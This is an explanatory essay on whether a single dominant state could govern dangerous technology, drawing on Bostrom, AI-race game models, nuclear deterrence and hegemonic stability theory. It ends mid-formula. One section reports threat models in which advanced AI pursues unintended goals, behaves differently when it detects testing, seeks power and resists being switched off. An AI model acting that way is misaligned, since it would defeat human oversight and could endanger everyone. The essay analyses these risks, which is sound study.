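# Hegemony by a single dominant power as a route to global governance against catastrophic technology

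## Bostrom's case for a dominant state as a source of global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger than it is today. He thinks a vulnerable world would need much closer policing of individuals and a reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems between states. Besides the more familiar options of treaties and a world government, he allows for a hegemon, a single state strong enough to impose rules on all the others. He mentions this idea only in one sentence of the main text, a parenthesis in the conclusion and an endnote. He offers it as a theoretical possibility and does not recommend it.

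### The urn and the default condition

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. A ball can't be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. His main illustration is a counterfactual history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any of millions of people could have destroyed a city, and some of them would have.

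The hypothesis predicts devastation only if civilization stays in today's world order, which Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept their own citizens reliably enough to make even the most strongly condemned acts virtually impossible. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. Third, a very large number of people and states act from a wide, recognizably human range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

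Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. This threshold is high by historical standards, though far short of extinction. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu, and in the Great Depression world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold there because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to escape it. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

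### Where ordinary motives are enough

Easy nuclear weapons would be a Type-1 vulnerability in Bostrom's scheme because they would make destruction easy enough for the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would choose to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. The argument for a hegemon draws mainly on his Type-2 vulnerabilities, which can lead to devastation even if no one is a fanatic.

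A Type-2a vulnerability gives a few powerful actors both the ability to devastate civilization and incentives to use it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, largely because neither could find the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, if one detonation could have destroyed warheads over a much wider radius, and if launches had been too hard to detect for either side to fire on warning, whichever side struck first would have annihilated the other and come through relatively unscathed. Even if both governments preferred peace, each might attack for fear that the other was about to.

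A Type-2b vulnerability gives very many actors an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and temperatures are on course to rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single emitter could ruin the planet, but nearly everyone gains a little from emitting. Bostrom also imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world does so. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that half.

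Better domestic surveillance solves neither problem. In "worse global warming", a government that could monitor all emissions within its borders could enforce any limits it chose, but enough governments would still have to adopt such limits. In "safe first strike", the dangerous actors are the governments themselves, and monitoring citizens does not reduce a government's incentive to strike. Surveillance might even make things worse, since, as Bostrom points out, the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He grants that surveillance could make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks a harmful net effect is equally plausible without a reliable way to settle international disputes.

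Bostrom also considers stopping technological development and changing people's motives. He dismisses a complete halt as unrealistic and ruinous. He thinks changing motives offers only partial protection, though it looks more promising for Type-2a than for other types of vulnerability because only a few states would have to change. A "safe first strike" would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. The remaining option is governance.

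### What the hegemony passage says

Bostrom defines global governance narrowly, as the capacity to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development of potential black balls and manage the very worst tragedies of the commons. It does not have to make states cooperate on anything else, and the hypothesis does not require it to work "using only fully legitimate means".

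Bostrom uses the example of a hegemon to illustrate how little his hypothesis requires. He writes that it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to be able, "in a sufficiently dire emergency, unilaterally to impose a stabilization scheme" on everyone else. In his conclusion, he briefly returns to the point, writing that the argument gives a reason to favour a governance regime capable of decisive action, "whether based on unilateral hegemonic strength or powerful multilateral institutions".

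The reason is *pro tanto*, meaning that it has some weight but other reasons may outweigh it. Bostrom says repeatedly that he has not weighed those other reasons. He writes almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he takes them to be well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks them weak. He does mention that a pernicious ideology or interest group might permanently capture a world regime. So the passage establishes at most that a dominant state would meet one requirement, not that such a state would be good, or better than a treaty.

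Bostrom's sufficiency claim concerns what a dominant state could do, but elsewhere he asks for governance that *reliably* solves the gravest problems. A superpower that could impose a solution but was unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices, or did not believe the warnings, would leave everyone as exposed as before. The argument therefore works only if the hegemon would also recognize the emergency and choose to act, which depends more on its politics than on its strength.

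Some of the idea's appeal comes from Bostrom's older concept of a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. A world government, a common institution with authority over all states, is therefore only one kind of singleton, and all kinds can solve global coordination problems.

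The hegemon in the 2019 paper may be less than a singleton. It has to be able to override other states in an emergency, which it could do without setting their taxes or drawing their borders. Bostrom is also much warier in the 2005 paper of states that get far ahead. Among the disasters that a singleton might avert if it formed early enough, he lists a single state gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm the rest of humanity or to seize enormous resources.

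### Treaties, world government and imposition

Bostrom objects to treaties mainly because they are slow. Somebody has to explain why an arrangement is needed, answer objections, negotiate terms and build the institutions. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. His main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have reduced it and saved a great deal of money, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion, but a black ball might give countries much stronger incentives to cheat or stay out, and much less time to reach agreement. The last moment for acting could even pass before everyone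 sees the danger, if the danger is easy to deny or if explaining it would spread it.

A world government would not need new consent from states for each emergency, and it could compel a holdout. But states would first have to agree to create it, and that agreement would be at least as hard to reach as any treaty. Bostrom thinks people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably accept world government if the alternative were something like a nuclear holocaust. However, they might not accept it before that danger was obvious.

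A hegemon's whole advantage is that it needs nobody's consent, so holdouts cannot veto its actions. Bostrom qualifies much of this advantage in note 54. He concedes that unilateral imposition may be faster, but only if some actor can impose its will single-handedly on the rest of the world, and where one actor is that strong, a "weak or latent" form of global governance "is presumably already in place". Hegemony is therefore no substitute for preparation, because a world without a hegemon cannot decide to use one when a threat appears. Comparing the two routes by speed is also a little unfair to treaties, since it counts the years of negotiation but not the time it took one state to become dominant. Dominance can also lapse before anyone needs it, as the American nuclear monopoly did within four years.

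The 2019 paper doesn't specify how strong a state must be to provide global governance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or coalition could become the "de facto world government" if it were much more powerful than the rest of the world combined. This standard is much higher than being the strongest state, and it may be higher than some emergencies require. A state might be able to shut down one rare technology everywhere without being able to govern other countries.

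### What a hegemon could and could not fix

The case for global governance is easiest to make for rivalry between states. Bostrom writes that effective governance would make the solution to "safe first strike" trivial, because the governing institution could forbid every state to use the technology destructively, order all nuclear weapons dismantled, and inspect as intrusively as necessary. Alternatively, it could keep an arsenal of its own as insurance against anyone breaking the ban. If that institution were a single state, only that state would have nuclear weapons. Its rivals' first strikes would no longer be a threat, but it could still devastate other countries and might have reasons to do so.

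A hegemon could similarly stop other countries from free-riding. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, it could make every other country cut its emissions, including those that refused to sign an agreement. But it would also have to cut its own emissions, and no one could force it to.

Type-1 vulnerabilities would require much more. If one person with a home laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions, peace between governments would not prevent it. Every state would need the means to catch that person beforehand, and Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack them. A well-run country that refused, perhaps because its constitution guarantees privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. A hegemon would therefore have to compel intensive policing everywhere, including in free and friendly countries. It is unsettled how much of this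 is necessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which refers to Bostrom's paper on this point, includes among its open research questions how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable after a successful American national AI project. It gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example.

A hegemon cannot prevent catastrophes that result from honest miscalculation. Bostrom uses the term Type-0 for technologies with a hidden risk that actors would have gone ahead with even if perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the harms. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. One government can make that mistake as easily as two hundred can. Bostrom adds in a note that leaders with great powers of surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions of this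 kind.

Some accidents result from failures of coordination. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom asks what would have happened if igniting the atmosphere by mistake had been as easy, a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo". In one version, the leaders of the Manhattan Project know of a 1 per cent chance that their bomb will end life on Earth, and know that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would presumably want humanity to wait, but might decide to test because they feared that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom counts this accident as Type-2a because rivalry would have caused it. A state without rivals could finish the ten years of study before deciding whether to test.

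### The race to superintelligence

Note 29 of Bostrom's paper suggests that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could be a real-world case of this kind. Competition could leave the leading developer to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends this to governments, suggesting that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

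To explain the mechanism, Bostrom cites a model he co-wrote. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner gets a working AI with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

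Suppose that all the capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the leader, to stay in front, has to cut its safety to that level. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, no cut is necessary. In short:

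leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, a leader that tried to be perfectly safe would lose, because the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.8 and would prefer that to the 0.5 it would get if the leader won. The leader has to lower its safety to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking even a perfectly safe leader, so the risk disappears.

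More competitors increase the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity stays at 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of about 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. Knowing the teams' capabilities can also increase the risk. If neither of the two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, both would choose full safety.

The model gives some support to hegemony, because a developer far enough ahead can be careful and still win. But in the formula, safety depends on the lead only through its ratio to enmity, so halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The model gives no reason to prefer dominance to friendship, except perhaps that one may be easier to achieve than the other.

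The model also makes several simplifying assumptions. Safety trades against speed one for one, all teams dislike each other equally, and everyone jumps straight to the equilibrium, with no sequence of moves in which to bargain or retaliate. The race also ends with the first AI, so only the winner's precautions matter. That last assumption leaves out much of the case for a hegemon. If the runner-up can still build its own system a year later, and does so carelessly, the leader's caution has only postponed the danger, and somebody has to stop the runner-up.

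The model also treats disaster as no worse than defeat by a hated rival, which seems wrong for a disaster that might kill everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race, a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the catastrophe can be worse than victory is good. If the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to win (0.1 on the paper's scale of uncertainty), the paper's formulas imply that racing is the only stable outcome as long as a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9 times, a mutual pause is also stable if each side trusts the other to keep it. Above that, a state does better to pause even while its rival races, so governments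 that fear catastrophe enough may hold back without an enforcer.

The same formulas also show why a lead is not enough for hegemony. A state with an advantage of 0.3 will pause whatever the other does. The laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, still races unless it thinks a catastrophe would be nearly four times as bad as winning would be good. A careful leader therefore needs some power over the laggard or some way to make it fear the technology itself. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model also has a single round, two players and a race that stops at the first success.

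*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much a rule binding everyone might help, though its competitors are companies instead of states. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If one lab adopts the same limit alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. The exact figures deserve little weight because the inputs are illustrative judgements. The gap between limiting one lab and limiting all of them is more useful, and it does not depend on whether a treaty or a hegemon imposes the limit. Nobody imposes such a limit at present. Six leading AI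 and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan notes that it provides for safety audits without setting penalties or a limit on speed.

Developers and officials already reason much like the leader in these models. American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for coordination first among democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian ones. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a full pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks.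 Amodei calls this a very substantial delay, since the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Nobody has worked out what a six-month lead would be on the scale of Δ, but it falls far short of what a state would need to dictate terms to everyone else.

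## How advanced AI could make one state dominant, and how rivals might respond

Even a lead of a few months could grow into dominance if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Some people expect that the first state to reach that point would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. Others doubt that such a lead would last, or that it would overcome a nuclear deterrent. Rivals might respond with sabotage or war before it became clear which view was right.

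### From better AI to dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems will at some point be able to do most or all of the research needed to improve AI, so human experts will no longer limit progress. Chips and energy may still be scarce, but AI can help with that too, for example by designing more efficient chips. The state with the best AI will then have the best AI researchers, so its AI will improve fastest and its lead will keep growing.

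That state then uses its lead in AI to automate its industries, hack into enemy networks, and build drone swarms and new weapons that conventional armies can't match. The last obstacle is nuclear retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the state could overcome this with better sensors and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. A state that could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself could then stop all their AI programmes, by threats or by force, and make its position permanent.

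The argument depends heavily on speed. Imagine a rival that follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. The ratio between their capabilities is:

gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

When a rival is six months behind, the leader is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

The rate of progress could change quickly. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival, and capability doubles yearly until AI can automate AI research, then monthly after that. When the leader reaches that point, it is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. By the time the rival reaches it, the leader has doubled its capability six more times and is 64 times as capable.

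These figures are illustrative. There is no agreed scale for AI capability, and an AI that is 64 times better on some scale might not help a navy find a submarine. If progress levels off, the rival catches up six months later, perhaps before the leader has built many of the weapons its AI designed. The calculation also assumes that the rival can't shorten the lag by copying the leader.

Slow progress in AI probably wouldn't produce a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence improved military power gradually, other states could keep up by building their own, and would have time to interfere if they couldn't. They conclude that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military power and also undermined nuclear deterrents.

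### Who wants a lead, and what for

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to keep a comfortable lead so that it can slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The lead would also give Washington bargaining power. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because it will know that "their only option is to come to the table", as Amadori and colleagues quote him.

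In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. In this version the dominant power would be a group of countries, though the United States would supply most of the AI.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, made a more detailed case in *2028* (2026), which compares two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports, stops Chinese companies from copying American models and speeds up its own use of AI. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for the technology. In the other, the United States does little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster, and its cheap systems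 spread through much of the world. Anthropic shares the worry that a close race discourages caution, and argues that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies of the first future, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

A state has a lead if its AI is better than other states' AI, but it is a hegemon only if it can make those states obey. Anthropic mainly wants the lead. It describes a continuing contest for influence rather than a race with a finish line. Even in its preferred future, China has AI by 2029 or 2030 that is comparable to the American models of 2028, and nothing in that future gives Washington the power to shut down a Chinese project. Aschenbrenner's plan is much closer to hegemony, because China would have no power to refuse its terms. His plan also relies on Washington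 caring about safety after it has won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the Trump administration has announced a pursuit of "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment.

### How long a lead might last

In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over China's best models at several months or more. The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, puts it at two to three months and adds that people once assumed it was over a year. By either estimate, a large advantage in computing power has given the United States a lead of only months. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, five times China's 15 per cent.

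Anthropic credits Chinese researchers with great talent, but attributes much of their success to two ways around American restrictions: access to restricted chips and distillation. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers, which gives them nearly the same capability at a fraction of the cost.

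Anthropic believes that closing both routes could produce the 12-to-24-month lead. That may be optimistic, because an American company could rule out distillation only by keeping its best models from its customers. It would then lose revenue, and the United States would lose some of the worldwide adoption that Anthropic also recommends. A rival could also steal a model outright. Katzke and Futerman doubt that an AI project could keep its model safe from a determined state, and they note that even the Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union.

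A country can also have the best AI but use it less than its rivals do. JPMorganChase describes an American strategy that concentrates on building the most advanced models and a Chinese one that increasingly aims to use good, cheap ones everywhere. Anthropic accepts that a country's faster adoption could outweigh its somewhat weaker models. Private companies own the leading American models, and the government can't assume they will cooperate. Segal describes a dispute that began in late 2025 over using Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

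Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, August 2026) concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It describes ways either Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power as AGI arrives. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* more bluntly calls it hubris for Washington to believe it can "lock in" a lasting advantage.

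### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case for doubting that AI could make one state militarily dominant, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

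A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. For example, if success depended on a thousand independent steps that each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the strike would have about a 37 per cent chance of success. The defender could lower the odds further by using decoys and by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks to keep hackers out. In Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger adds that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose.

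Missile defence has a similar problem. An attacker can use missiles that change course at random, or avoid missiles altogether by smuggling small bombs into the enemy's country or leaving them on the seabed. Fearon points out that Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have encouraged it to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

He also thinks nuclear weapons have changed what strength can achieve. In earlier conflicts between great powers, the stronger side usually won. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. The United States is vastly stronger than North Korea but hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. A would-be hegemon might therefore be able to make other nuclear powers abandon a technology they cared little about, but probably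 not one they believed their survival depended on.

This argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, and most have none. Countermeasures take time, so a state that began hiding its weapons only after its rival's AI had taken off might be too late. Some countermeasures, such as bombs hidden in foreign cities or missiles that nobody can recall, would make the world more dangerous even if they worked. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, though he considers that fanciful.

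The remaining disagreement is over how to reason about superintelligence. Fearon doubts the value of defining something nobody can yet conceive of, and prefers to ask what it could not do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compares people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but a much weaker reason to expect the opposite. A government planning to become a hegemon would need some confidence that its first strike would work.

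### Sabotage and preventive attack

A state that expected advanced AI to give a rival a decisive advantage might not wait to find out whether it was right. It would have a strong motive for a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes using that motive to keep the peace. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which they model on mutual assured destruction, states would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. They could secretly corrupt its training runs or, if necessary, physically damage its data centres. States would not make such a bid because they would expect others to sabotage it.

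If the threat of sabotage worked, it would slow dangerous AI development without a treaty or a hegemon. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that it would work only if AI projects were secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. The projects are currently fairly easy to see and attack because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change.

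It is also unclear whether governments would carry out the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, gives several reasons for doubt. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take the same risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so an AI race would also make the existing conflict over the island more dangerous.

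The leading state might also attack. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller notes that preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and wanted to keep its advantage. He adds that leaders' beliefs about the race matter more for deterrence than how fast the technology is actually advancing.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two premises that advocates of racing accept: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both are true and China can steal an American project's secrets, it can keep up and the United States gains little. If China can't steal them, it may attack, perhaps using only hackers or conventional weapons in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

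By this reasoning, policies that created a secure lead could also be dangerous. Distillation and chip smuggling let China stay close to the frontier, which gives it less reason to attack. Stopping both might make an attack more likely if Beijing believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage. A modest lead in commercial AI would alarm Beijing less.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The lone racer gets so little because it risks war, loss of control over its AI, and a seizure of power at home by whoever controls the system.

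Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back then has an expected value of 10*p*, and racing has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even weak verification would be enough to justify it. This result depends on the value of winning alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If it were more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other side did. A government that wanted hegemony for its own sake might value winning alone that highly, but Katzke and Futerman assume that states want only security.

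Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation. In both models, though, the dangers can restrain governments only if those governments believe in them.

### How an AI could become the hegemon

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names three dangers of racing: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Losing control would defeat the purpose of hegemony even for the winner. A state that used superintelligence to dominate the world would depend on a system stronger than every army, including its own, and could not force the system to obey if it stopped doing so. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch", the authority at the top of the international order.

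Humans could lose control of an advanced AI in several ways. Developers might specify the wrong goal, or the AI might learn a different goal that produced the same behaviour during training. Current systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence. An AI could be dangerous without hating people, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal and it might take them from humans. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. The result could be the machine singleton that Bostrom allows for, with no human government in charge.

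Researchers dispute how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the probability, but argue that it is highest in the case where superintelligence would bring dominance. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. If capability doubled every month, a method that worked on today's system would have to work six months later on one 64 times as capable. A large lead would let a state slow down, as in the safety-and-lead model, but that would give its rivals time to catch up.

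### What if the rival doesn't stop?

Advocates of racing reply that all these dangers remain if the other side wins. Katzke and Futerman show why this argument has force. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead, because losing control is less likely.

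The example leaves out the risk that going ahead would start a war. It also treats defeat by China as no better than human extinction, which is hard to accept from the point of view of humanity as a whole. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, and concluded that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. But governments may well reason as the example suggests, in which case an agreement that brought the 20 per cent below 10 would reverse the conclusion.

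There are few signs of such an agreement. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the contest between the superpowers as barely controlled and sees little prospect of AI arms control. It is less clear whether China is racing. Anthropic stresses that Beijing is highly motivated to lead and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not appear, at least publicly, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. Both may be right, since a country can invest heavily in AI without aiming at superintelligence. In that case, an American bid to become dominant by winning a race to superintelligence could cause China to start racing.

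Still, even if China is holding back now, it might not do so later. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could be verified because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other countries could easily see. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement that relies on monitoring large data centres would then no longer be enough.

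## How a dominant state would control a technology worldwide

A state that won the AI race would still have to make other countries obey its rules. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about when a dominant state will uphold an international order, but they have written mainly about trade and money. A ban on a dangerous technology is harder to uphold than trade or monetary rules. The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons but did not stop the Soviet Union from developing its own.

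### When one state will pay for everyone

Keohane's *The demand for international regimes* (1982) defines hegemonic stability theory as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. The theory grew out of the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's work on the 1930s. DeLong's *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony* recounts that Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the Great Depression on the lack of a state both willing and able to stabilize the world economy. Britain had become too weak, and the United States, though the strongest country, was too inward-looking to act.

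The logic rests on public goods, which benefit every state whether or not it helped to pay. Suppose a public good costs *C* and brings benefits worth *B* in total, of which one state receives a share *a*. That state will pay the whole cost by itself if:

*aB* > *C*

Suppose the total benefit, *B*, is 100 and the cost, *C*, is 30. If ten states each receive a tenth of the benefit, a state that paid alone would spend 30 to gain 10, so none of them does, even though the world would gain 70 overall. A state that receives 40 per cent of the benefit would gain 40 by spending 30, so it will pay even if no other state contributes.

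In this version, the hegemon is a benefactor and small states benefit without contributing. Robert Gilpin, the other main figure behind the theory, put more weight on power and self-interest. The article *Hegemonic stability theory* describes a similar version, in which the dominant state wants open trade because it gains income and political power from it, and uses its economic and military strength to "entice or compel" other states to go along.

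Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that both versions assume that the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively. If they can, a hegemon's decline may leave the world better off. Suppose the 40 per cent state shrinks to 25 per cent and two others grow to match it. None of them would spend 30 to gain 25, but if they share the cost, each pays 10 and comes out 15 ahead. They may also buy more protection. The old hegemon would have refused a second stage that cost 45 and brought another 100 in benefits, since its share was worth only 40, but the three together would receive 75. A small group of powerful states could therefore do a hegemon's job, provided its members trusted each other to pay.

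A ban on a dangerous technology needs more than a generous hegemon. A small country that contributes nothing to a stable currency does little harm, but if nine countries give up a technology that could devastate civilization and the tenth builds it, the nine have gained very little. Even if each of ten capable states had a 95 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would obey is only about 60 per cent. The hegemon has to pay its own costs and also compel everyone else. If *K* is the cost of compulsion, it will act only if:

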